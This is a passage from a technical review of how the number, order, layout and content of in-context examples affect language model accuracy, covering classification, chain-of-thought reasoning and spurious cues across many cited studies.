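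So a long prompt can be steadier under random shuffling and still more vulnerable to having its examples grouped by label, because a random shuffle rarely groups them when k is large. With two positive and two negative examples, a third of all orders keep each label together. With four of each, the share is 1 in 35, and with eight of each it is about 1 in 6,400. But someone who copies examples from a spreadsheet sorted by category will get the grouped order every time.

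Orders that can trigger recency bias do not become rarer in the same way. The last two examples share a label in a third of the orders when k = 4 and in almost half when k is large. A longer prompt weakens the effect of these endings only if the final examples lose influence relative to the rest.

### Why a random shuffle might matter less

Another experiment by Bertsch and colleagues suggests a reason for the lower flip rate. A transformer normally processes each example using all the text before it, so moving one example changes how the model represents that example and those after it. To test how much of this context the model needs, they divided a Banking-77 prompt of 500 examples into blocks of 50 and limited which earlier text each block could attend to. The test query could still attend to every example.

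| Text available to each block of examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything before it (ordinary attention) | 80.0% |
| Only the block itself | 18.7% |
| The block itself and the one before it | 51.2% |
| The block itself and the first block | 62.2% |
| The block itself, the first block and the one before it | 75.1% |
| The block itself, the first block and the two before it | 77.5% |

The first block matters because transformers tend to attend heavily to the start of a text, whatever it contains, and work badly without it. When examples could attend only to the first block and two neighbouring blocks, the model did almost as well as with ordinary attention, even though most examples could no longer attend to most of the others. Bertsch and colleagues infer that long prompts help mainly because the test query can attend to relevant examples among many, and much less because the model combines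 all the examples into a better rule.

They did not shuffle examples under block attention, so the link between block attention and sensitivity to order is an inference. If an example's representation depends mostly on its neighbours, moving it from position 100 to position 900 should change that representation little, because the new neighbours are of the same general kind. In a prompt with four examples, by contrast, a single swap can change most of what precedes an example.

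This reasoning is also consistent with the harm from grouping examples by label. A block of 50 randomly ordered Clinic-150 examples contains about 43 different labels, compared with about seven in a block from the sorted prompt. Bertsch and colleagues likewise suggest that the model needs to process examples near others with different labels. Blocks of fewer than ten examples also did badly, with accuracy close to zero on Banking-77.

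Recency bias could remain even if each example had the same representation in every position, because the test query might still attend more to the nearest examples. Randomly shuffling the examples with and without block attention would help distinguish this source of order sensitivity from changes in the examples' representations.

### Newer models with 8 to 28 examples

Order still matters a good deal at more ordinary shot counts. Li and colleagues tested ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, on 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. Averaged over models and datasets, sensitivity to the order of the examples was 2.0 points, nearly as high as the 2.3 points for sensitivity to which examples were used.

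GPT-5 nano was no steadier than the open models. It was slightly more sensitive to the order of the examples (2.3 points) than to their selection (2.0 points). Within some model families, larger models were steadier. In the Qwen2.5 series, order sensitivity fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion.

In some cases, the effect of order was much larger than average. GPT-5 nano had an order sensitivity of 0.9 points when it sorted news articles by location, but 6.1 points on DBpedia, where it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Llama-3.1-8B had an average accuracy of only 32.6% on DBpedia. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on a separate set of labelled cases and kept the best one, which raised accuracy on the test set to 63.7%. The prompts had 28 examples, more than Zhao and colleagues tried.

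These results are not directly comparable with those of Bertsch and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because Li and colleagues did not vary the number of examples within a task. They used two examples per label for most classification datasets, so the number of examples depended on the dataset. Order sensitivity was 2.7 points both on AG News with 8 examples and on DBpedia with 28, but this doesn't show what it would have been on AG News with 28. All of their prompts were also much closer in length to the 10-example prompts of Bertsch and colleagues than to the 1,000-example ones.

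They also used a different measure. Bertsch and colleagues counted flips, while Li and colleagues measured the spread in accuracy, and the two need not shrink at the same rate. Suppose that switching from one order to another moves a share f of N test cases from right to wrong or back, and that each case switches independently of the others. The expected spread in accuracy is then

standard deviation = √(f / 2N)

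With 500 test cases, the number Li and colleagues used, a switching rate of 20% gives a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.4 points. Halving the switching rate to 10% reduces the standard deviation only to 1.0 points, or 71% of its original value.

Swings as wide as the ones from 2021 require many cases to switch together. Recency bias can cause this because it pushes a large share of the predictions towards one label at once. The average spread of 2.0 points in the study by Li and colleagues probably includes some joint switching too. If cases switched independently, 40% of them would have to switch between two orders to produce a spread that wide.

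Model generation only partly explains why some studies find greater stability with more examples and others do not. The GPT-2 models that Lu and colleagues tested with longer prompts did not become steadier, but they were small and weak, so they are a poor guide to later models. However, the results for GPT-5 nano and Llama-3.1-8B on DBpedia show that a newer model can still be very sensitive to order when it has few examples. The evidence for greater stability comes from much longer prompts, and most of it from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

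### The worst order

A randomly ordered prompt usually gives a typical result, but some orders do much worse. The number of possible orders grows as the factorial of the number of examples, so four examples have 24 orders and eight have 40,320. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured average and worst-case scores for Llama-3-8B after ordinary fine-tuning on prompts with examples. They used four tasks left out of the fine-tuning, two with short answers and two with longer ones, and scored answers by their overlap with a reference answer. For the worst case, they took the lowest-scoring order for each question separately.

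| Examples | Possible orders | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 24 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| 16 | 2 × 10¹³ | 66.9 | 21.3 |
| 32 | 3 × 10³⁵ | 67.4 | 19.3 |
| 64 | 1 × 10⁸⁹ | 68.1 | 20.6 |

The average score rose by about 11 points, while the worst-case score fell by about 29. The contrast was sharpest on CoLA, a short-answer task in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. As the number of examples grew from 2 to 64, the average on CoLA rose from 62.0 to 72.2 and the worst-case score fell from 58.0 to 8.7. With 64 examples, at least one of the orders tried led to a wrong answer for more than nine sentences in ten. No search can cover all the orders of 16 or more examples, so the true worst-case scores may be even lower.

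This does not show that each reordering does more harm in a longer prompt. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under 90% of orders, and outcomes for different orders are independent. The chance that it is right under both of two orders is 81%, and the chance that it is right under all of 24 orders is 8%, although its sensitivity to any single reordering is the same. A fair comparison between shot counts would try the same number of orders at each. The worst case also does not always fall as the number of orders grows. For Mistral-7B, it was 50.4 with four examples (24 possible orders) and 50.7 with five (120 possible orders).

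Whether the worst case matters depends on who controls the prompt. Chen and colleagues treat reordering as an attack, in which someone rearranges harmless examples to get a bad answer. They counted an attack as successful if the score for a question fell to half its average or less. On two tasks with longer answers, using prompts of two to six examples, trying every order succeeded for over 50% of the questions on one task and over 80% on the other. The worst case matters less to a user who shuffles the examples once and keeps that order for every question, because an order that ruins one answer may be fine for the next. For that user, the average column is a better guide, and the grouped prompts of Bertsch and colleagues are a better example of what can go wrong.

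Extra training can reduce sensitivity to order but not remove it. In Chen and colleagues' method, a second network searches for harmful orders while the language model learns to answer correctly despite them. After training with five examples per prompt, the worst-case score at 64 examples was 28.2 instead of 20.6, and the average was 70.4 instead of 68.1. Shuffling the examples during training helped much less, raising the worst-case score at four examples from 30.6 to 31.8.

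### Layout and wording

Changing the layout, unlike changing the order, usually alters every example in the prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied spacing, capital letters, punctuation and the numbering of options, while keeping the examples and their order fixed. With ten formats tested on each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76. In one task, adding colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 33.2% to 61.2%.

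Sclar and colleagues report that models remain sensitive to format when the prompt has more examples, and later papers often repeat this finding. But Sclar's study compared only one example with five, so it doesn't show how sensitive models would be with fifty or a thousand.

The scoring method also affects the size of the gap. The median gap of 7.5 points comes from ranking only the allowed answers. When Sclar and colleagues instead required the model's output to begin with the right answer, the median gap was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Many of the additional errors were outputs that matched none of the allowed answers. With five examples and this stricter scoring, Llama-2-7B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of its outputs that were valid.

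Examples might help a model give valid answers by showing it what they look like. Bertsch and colleagues found some support for this when they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B answer freely on Clinic-150. Invalid labels kept getting rarer with more examples, even after accuracy had levelled off. However, their main experiments restricted the models to valid labels, so the flip rates from those experiments don't reflect failures caused by invalid labels.

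More recent models are still sensitive to small changes in layout. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates examples. Across 30 characters, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 29 points for Gemma-2-9B. For GPT-4o it ranged from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". GPT-4o was usually less fragile than this range suggests. Its average was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance between characters.

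Su and colleagues also varied the number of examples on Banking-77, using either a space or a line break as the separator. The choice made a large difference at every shot count, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the separator. They report using two to ten examples, but this probably isn't the total. They had replaced the category names with codes such as "class_00", which a model cannot guess, and ten examples would reveal at most ten codes. The model could reach 80% only if they counted examples per category, which would make up to 770 in total, or used only some of the 77 categories. If they counted per category, a poor separator can greatly reduce accuracy even in a many-shot prompt.

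The theory of Tong and colleagues helps explain why the effects of some changes fade with more examples while others don't. Examples can outweigh an instruction, unless each example comes with a different wrong instruction, which adds a new source of confusion. When Tong and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in these inconsistent instructions, the sensitivity persisted and even grew with more examples.

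A bad separator may also make it harder for the model to learn from each example. Su and colleagues found some evidence for this in a task where the model looks up an entry in a list. With line breaks instead of spaces, Llama-3.1-8B gave 25% more attention to the relevant entry.

The log-odds from the previous section can illustrate both kinds of change. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer start at −2 and each example adds 0.5. A poorly worded instruction at the top of the prompt might lower the starting point to −3. A bad layout might leave the starting point at −2 but make each example add only 0.1. The probability of the right answer would then be as follows:

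| | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt | 12% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Poor instruction at the top | 5% | 27% | 88% | 100% |
| Layout that obscures each example | 12% | 17% | 27% | 88% |

In this invented case, the drop caused by the poor instruction peaks early and is nearly gone by 40 examples. This is the pattern behind de Wynter's finding that the style of the prompt stops mattering with very many examples. The drop caused by the bad layout grows from 33 points at four examples to 68 at ten before it starts to shrink. Someone who tested this layout with up to ten examples would conclude that more examples increase format sensitivity. Real layouts may not behave so simply, but the case shows why results from short prompts are not enough to establish what happens in long ones.

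Using a larger model does not reliably reduce this sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that sensitivity to the prompt does not disappear with scale. In tests by Su and colleagues, the choice of separator changed accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

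Telling the model which separator the prompt uses often worked better. Adding one line naming the separator raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on CommonsenseQA across all separators from 29.9% to 57.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 52.2% to 77.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 81.7% without the line, gained only 1.5 points.

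## Is it different when the examples contain worked reasoning?

A worked reasoning example, also called a chain-of-thought demonstration, shows the steps to an answer as well as the answer. For a school word problem, it might read: "There were 15 trees and now there are 21, so the workers planted 21 − 15 = 6. The answer is 6." The evidence that reordering the examples affects results less in long prompts comes from classification, where a model can do well by finding a similar example and reusing its label. Reusing an answer is little help with a geometry problem, because the correct answer may appear nowhere in the prompt.

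In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern carries over to reasoning. They compared school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions about detective novels (DetectiveQA) with Banking-77 and other short-answer tasks. Four of their eight models answer without a separate reasoning stage: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion). The other four are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer: Qwen3 (8 and 14 billion), QwQ (32 billion) and DeepSeek-R1 (685 billion). The tests stopped at 128 examples because a worked geometry example can be 30 times as long as a banking query.

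### Accuracy from 16 to 128 examples

On the short-answer tasks, accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples. On the reasoning tasks, the accuracy of models without a reasoning stage was erratic and often fell, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama could get worse. The reasoning models improved on mathematics. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while it generated 24% less reasoning.

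The results for single tasks are less regular, as the table shows for Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that Chung and colleagues added for a later experiment.

| Accuracy (%) | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
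| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

All of Qwen3-14B's gain on geometry came between 64 and 128 examples, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing there. The fall on DetectiveQA is less serious than it looks, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 154 questions, where a 3-point drop would be about five questions.

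"Often got worse" also slightly overstates the results for the models without a reasoning stage. Chung and colleagues plot accuracy in standard deviations from each curve's average, which makes a one-point drop look as steep as a ten-point drop. When they averaged accuracy over five orderings of a new set of geometry examples, Qwen2.5-14B stayed between 57% and 59% from 16 to 90 examples, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%.

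To test what reasoning models take from extra examples, Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced the reasoning in all the examples with the reasoning from the first one. With 16 geometry examples, the swap made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.5, so the models did make some use of the reasoning. But Qwen3-8B still gained 8.1 points between 16 and 128 examples with the copied reasoning, compared with 9.4 with the original. Qwen3-14B gained 3.5 points with the copied reasoning and 6.9 with the original. The gains that remained after the swap must come from something else, such as the questions, the answers or the format.

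### Does order matter more as the prompt grows?

Chung and colleagues also ran the same examples in five random orders and report that, on reasoning tasks, the spread in accuracy grows with the number of examples. That would be the reverse of the finding for classification. They repeated the test on a fresh set of examples, and the figures below are the standard deviations from that repeat over five orders, in percentage points. The longest prompts had 90 examples for geometry and 128 for number theory.

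| Model and task | Source of the reasoning | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Dataset | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | The model itself | 1.19 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | Dataset | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | The model itself | 0.72 | 1.13 | 1.62 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | A stronger model | 2.05 | 2.06 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
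| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Dataset | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | The model itself | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Dataset | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | The model itself | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | A stronger model | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.01 |

The spread rose in five rows and fell in five between the shortest and longest prompts. The first row fits the claim well, but Qwen3-14B with the dataset's reasoning shows no trend.

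Five orders are too few to establish from any one row whether the spread changed. If the true spread were the same at both lengths and the scores were roughly bell-shaped, two estimates from five orders each would still differ by a factor of 1.9 or more, as in the first row, about one time in four. A factor above 3.1 would be significant at the usual 5% level. Two rows exceed that threshold, but in opposite directions. When a stronger model wrote the reasoning, the spread more than tripled for Qwen3-8B and fell by almost three quarters for Llama-3.1-8B.

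Some of the smaller spreads may be due to chance rather than the order of the examples. The models ran with their makers' recommended settings, which for Qwen3 include random sampling, so some answers would change even if the examples stayed in the same order. The number theory percentages are consistent with a test of 540 questions. If answers switch independently, the formula given earlier implies that a spread of 0.76 points requires only about 6% of them to switch between right and wrong from run to run.

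Five orders are still enough to show a large effect. With the dataset's reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B's spread of 3.6 to 8.1 points is too wide to be explained by answers switching independently, even if every answer switched, so order clearly matters for that model. The evidence that order matters more with more examples is weak and comes mainly from prompts with the dataset's reasoning, where the spread rose in three of four rows.

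In the few-shot range, the order of examples seems to matter no more for mathematics than for classification. With eight examples, Li and colleagues found an average order sensitivity of 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, slightly lower than on any of their five classification tasks. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output) were more sensitive on MATH, at 3.0 and 4.4 points, but they solved only about 12% of the problems. The best order for GSM8K did no better than a random order when reused for MATH, and vice versa.

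### Why similar questions can mislead

Retrieving examples that resemble the test case reliably improves a prompt for classification, but it can hurt on reasoning tasks. For each test question, Chung and colleagues built one prompt from the most similar training questions and another from the least similar. The similar examples did better on Banking-77, a classification task, but on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA they did worse than both the dissimilar examples and an unsorted set.

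One of their geometry cases shows how this can happen. The test question gives a right-angled triangle with short sides of 60 and 80. A perpendicular from the right angle divides the longest side in two, and the question asks for the length of one of the pieces. The longest side is 100, and similar triangles give 80 × 80/100 = 64. The retrieved example also has a diagram of right-angled triangles and asks for a length, but its triangles have angles of 60°, so its solution halves 24 to get 12 and halves again to get 6. Halving doesn't work for the test triangle, which has different angles. Geometry problems with similar wording may need different methods, unlike similarly worded banking queries, which usually belong in the same category.

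*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of failure in reasoning models. In one problem, the model had to find ways to fill some of 16 chairs so that no occupied chair had both neighbours occupied. The retrieved example involved a rule about adjacent pairs, and the model then applied the much stricter condition that no two adjacent chairs could be occupied.

Their other main case is less convincing. The problem was to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the model took from the example the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but it is correct. A number is divisible by 11 only if its two sums of alternate digits differ by a multiple of 11. Here the two sums total 36, so their difference is even, and it cannot exceed 16, so it must be zero. The model may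 have skipped this argument, and the last digit must also be even for the number to be divisible by 22.

Similar examples also tend to resemble one another, so a lack of variety might explain part of the harm in Chung and colleagues' test.

### Examples in the model's own words

Chung and colleagues propose two principles for choosing and ordering worked examples. The first is that the examples should be easy for the model to follow. To test this, they had models write their own solutions, ten per training question, and used these in place of the dataset's solutions. In their tables, "Origin" means the dataset's solutions, "First" means the first solution the model wrote, right or wrong, and "Wrong" means solutions with a wrong final answer. They used "First" for the Qwen3 models because those models made too few mistakes to fill a prompt with wrong solutions.

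Models usually scored higher with examples they had written themselves than with the dataset's solutions, even when their own examples were wrong. With 16 geometry examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.6% with the dataset's solutions and 35.6% with its own wrong ones, and the spread in its scores across example orders fell from 3.6 points to 0.7. For this model, changing who wrote the examples improved stability far more than changing their number did. Llama's gain didn't come from learning the answers in these examples, since they were wrong. The dataset's solutions probably pull the model away from the style in which it reasons best.

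The advantage of self-written examples over a stronger model's depends on the length of the prompt. On number theory, Qwen3-8B did better with Qwen3-14B's solutions at 16 and 32 examples (89.6% against 87.4% at 32) and better with its own solutions at 64 and 128 (88.5% against 81.2% at 128). Chung and colleagues also argue that stronger models gain less from self-written examples because they can follow any competent solution. But in their repeat test on number theory, the stronger model gained more. Averaged over the four prompt lengths, self-written examples added 3.7 points for Qwen3-14B and 1.8 for Qwen3-8B.

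### Smooth progressions

The second principle is that each example should lead gradually to the next. An earlier paper, *Let's Learn Step by Step* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), arranged examples from easy to hard and reports that this helped several open models. Human experts judged the difficulty, or it was estimated from measures such as how unpredictable the text was to the model.

Chung and colleagues measure smoothness by geometry instead of difficulty. An embedding model turns each example, including its reasoning, into a vector e, so that similar texts get nearby vectors. An order of examples then traces a path, and the turn at example i is the angle

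θᵢ = arccos [ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (|eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁| × |eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ|) ]

The total curvature is the sum of these angles from the second example to the second-to-last. If three examples lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, visiting them in that order gives 0°, while the order 0, 2, 1 doubles back and gives 180°.

Across random orders of 128 examples, curvature and accuracy had a correlation of −0.55, so smoother orders tended to score higher. The correlations for the three tasks ranged from −0.47 to −0.63. If each task had only the five orders from the earlier test, none of these three correlations would be significant at the 5% level, since a correlation over five points has to reach 0.88 in magnitude.

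Reversing the order of the examples leaves every angle the same, so the reversed order is just as smooth. Curvature therefore can't capture whether the examples build from basic to advanced, as in the textbook to which Chung and colleagues compare a smooth order.

They also use curvature to explain why order might matter more in long prompts, arguing that a long random order is more likely to contain a sharp jump. But nearly every long random order contains many sharp jumps. As the number of examples grows, the average turn varies less between orders but the total varies more, so the explanation works only if accuracy depends on the total.

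Finding the smoothest order exactly would mean checking every possible one. The method of Chung and colleagues, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, approximates it by treating the examples as cities on a salesman's route:

1. It gives each step from one example to another a cost, which is the distance between them plus a penalty for turning. The penalty is highest when the step skips over an example that lies in between.
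2. It builds a round trip by always moving to the cheapest next example, then reverses stretches of the route wherever that lowers the cost.
3. It cuts the round trip at its longest step, repeats the process from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest result.

Despite its name, the method only reorders examples and does not select them. It takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

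The largest gain was 5.42 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples (75.4% to 80.8%). Across all 24 combinations of task, model and prompt length in the main comparison, accuracy was higher in the smooth order than in the original one in 18, equal in one and lower in five, with an average gain of 1.6 points. Even in the smooth order, GPT-5.2's accuracy on geometry was lower with 128 examples (76.0%) than with 16 (81.2%).

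A better test of the principle compares smooth orders with deliberately jagged ones that still keep related examples close together. Chung and colleagues did this on number theory and geometry, using a second embedding model, and the smooth order won all 16 comparisons. Averaged over both tasks and both models, its lead was as follows:

| Number of examples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
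| Lead of smooth over jagged order (points) | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

These are averages of four single runs, so the decline may be partly chance. Still, if order mattered more in longer prompts, the lead of smooth orders over jagged ones should have grown. On number theory, the smooth orders in this test did no better than the original order, so their lead came entirely from jagged orders lowering performance.

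### Should a reasoning model get examples at all?

The best-known advice is to give no examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, reports that few-shot prompts "consistently" lower the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem and the output format instead. It gives no figures for the drop.

Wang and colleagues gave solutions written by R1 to three Qwen3 models and two models distilled from R1. The solutions were for questions similar to the test question. Every model did worse than with no examples, and accuracy fell further as the number of examples grew. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16% and three by up to 35%. On graduate-level science questions, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8%. Poor examples can't fully explain the drop, since the distilled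 models had learned from R1's solutions. The choice of similar questions may be part of the reason.

The examples did contain useful information. Wang and colleagues had the model compare the example with the new problem, write down which strategies carry over, and then solve the problem with the example removed. This usually raised accuracy above the level with no examples. GPT-4.1 went from 34% to 48% on AIME.

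Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion about ordinary examples. On the 2024 AIME, their 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 10.0% with no examples, 56.7% with one, 30.0% with three and 43.3% with five. One example was best or joint best for all four models in that test. The scores fit a test of 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the results with one and five examples differ by only a few problems.

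The 10.0% is suspiciously low, given that the full R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest in DeepSeek's own tests. The distilled model produced an average of 414 second thoughts, such as "Wait", per problem with no examples, and only 2.6 with five. Ge and colleagues call this overthinking, but it looks more like a model stuck in a loop, which can happen when the software always picks the most probable next word, as theirs did. The examples may have helped only by breaking the loop. Their 8-billion-parameter R1 model scored higher without examples, at 36.7%, but fell to 23.3% with five, and it lost accuracy on four of the six tests. So the results may conflict less with DeepSeek's advice than they seem to.

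Strong models without a reasoning stage often gain little from worked examples either. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that part of the apparent benefit on GSM8K came from the scoring software, which took the last number in the output as the answer even though the prompt asked for the answer in a box. Examples led models to end with the answer, as the scoring required. With the scoring corrected, prompts without examples did best in most settings, regardless of how many examples the other prompts contained, though older and weaker models such as Llama-2-7B still gained from examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference to the Qwen2.5 models. A model that uses its examples so little will also be insensitive to their order, which may partly explain the small spreads on GSM8K.

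These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning models improve between 16 and 128 examples. Wang and colleagues tested up to three examples and Ge and colleagues up to five, so accuracy could fall with the first few examples and recover later. Testing one reasoning model with zero to 128 examples, all drawn from the same pool of solutions, would show whether this happens.

The harm may also be specific to hard problems with long solutions. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B improved from 81.9% with one example to 88.6% with four when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, it improved from 89.9% to 95.2%, so reasoning lowered accuracy on these tasks but adding examples did not.

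Other developers' advice is milder than DeepSeek's. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, written for models from 2025, says that examples help reasoning models less than they help other models. OpenAI's general advice, as the programmer Simon Willison quotes it, is to try a prompt without examples first, then add some if the output has complex requirements. Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* recommends examples of how to think through a problem, but says Claude may do better with "free rein".

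## Do more examples strengthen or weaken reliance on spurious cues?

Adding examples to a prompt can reinforce a spurious cue that the examples themselves contain. When the model learned the cue in training, however, the examples may be the only part of the prompt that contradicts it. For instance, a model that expects every peacock to have two legs might count more carefully after seeing a three-legged cat and a five-legged dog, each labeled with the correct number of legs.

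### Words and sentences planted in the examples

Tang and colleagues planted the word "movie" in examples with one label and test cases with the other. They also tried letters, symbols, rare words, a neutral sentence ("This is a shortcut.") and Shakespearean style as triggers. Most of their prompts had four examples. Adding a trigger only to the examples or only to the test cases usually changed accuracy by less than five points, so the larger drops below must come from the link between trigger and label. The figures are averages over three sets of reviews and one set of social media posts that the model had to classify as offensive or not.

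| Model | Accuracy without a trigger | Drop with "movie" | Drop with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| OPT, 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Tang's team concludes that larger models rely more on such cues. The results with the single word support this for the largest model, but the sentence reduced performance almost equally at every size. The team also reports the trend for tasks in which the model had to find a director's name or a departure date in a text, but the 13-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy than the 1.3-billion-parameter one in all four comparisons.

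Even an infrequent cue can have an effect. In prompts of eight examples, placing a trigger in one example lowered accuracy more than placing it in four. The trigger did the most harm at the end of each text and the least at random positions.

In one test, Tang and colleagues varied the number of examples from two to eight, using film reviews and the sentence trigger. The drop in accuracy generally shrank as they added examples. It peaked at two examples for the three smaller OPT models and at four for the largest model.

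### Length as a cue

Adding examples had the opposite effect when the cue was the length of the text. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, built prompts in which the examples with one label were among the longest in the dataset and those with the other were among the shortest. They sorted the test cases into six groups by length. A model that has learned the cue does well on test cases whose length matches their label in the prompt and badly on the rest.

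The experiments used 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32 examples with Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters). The length bias generally appeared at around eight examples and tended to grow as more were added, even though the cue became weaker. A prompt with two examples can use the single longest and single shortest text, while a prompt with 32 has to include less extreme ones, so the average difference in length between the labels shrinks. In a separate test with 16 examples, an average difference of about three words was enough to produce some bias.

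Model size had no consistent effect on the length bias in OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. This finding and the flat results for the planted sentence give little support to a general rule that bigger models rely more on cues, at least among these small and fairly old models.

One possible reason that more examples weaken reliance on the planted sentence but strengthen reliance on length is that the sentence is tied to only one label. Suppose it marks positive reviews. A negative review without it fits the rule "sort by sentiment", but the rule "the sentence means positive" doesn't predict that review's label. Each negative example is therefore some evidence for sentiment. Length predicts the label of every example, because short texts have one label and long texts the other, so no example favours the core feature over length.

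But this explanation conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that a trigger in one of eight examples did more harm than a trigger in four of eight. The explanation implies the opposite, because more examples would favour sentiment when only one contains the trigger.

The difference may instead come from the tasks. Classifying the sentiment of film reviews is easy, and sentiment comes up often in a language model's training data. Schoch and Ji highlight results on PAWS, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and on HANS, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. Both datasets are hard by design, and a model that is unsure of the real task may rely more on a spurious cue. Testing both cues on both kinds of task, with 2 to 32 examples, would help separate these explanations.

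### Correct examples that fit the wrong rule

Ordinary correct examples can also mislead models, even without artificial triggers or extreme lengths. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, two of them for tasks with correct but misleading examples.

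In one of these tasks, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. Suppose Anna can play a game with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50. She plays and loses $50. The expected value was 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = $85, so she was right to play even though she lost. But in all the examples in the prompt, the good bets win and the bad bets lose. A model can therefore explain every answer by looking only at the outcome, and that rule gives the wrong answer for Anna.

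Larger models tended to fail more often, perhaps because noticing the pattern in the outcomes takes some ability. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 reversed this trend on hindsight neglect, and McKenzie and colleagues note that performance on several of the winning tasks recovered in the largest versions of Google's PaLM. Because the outcome matches the expected value in every example in the prompt, a model that passes must have learned to prefer expected value elsewhere, most likely in training.

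In the other task, repetitive algebra, the examples in the prompt are sums that all have the same answer as the test question, except the last one. A model that copies the most recent answer gets the question wrong, while one that copies the most common answer gets it right without doing any algebra.

When Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 models examples that fit two rules equally well, the models strongly favoured sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. Labels or instructions that named the less favoured feature often failed to overcome a strong preference. The study compared features and wordings rather than shot counts, but it suggests that adding examples will have different effects on different cues, because a model starts out inclined towards some and against others.

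### Can training make in-context learning resist a cue?

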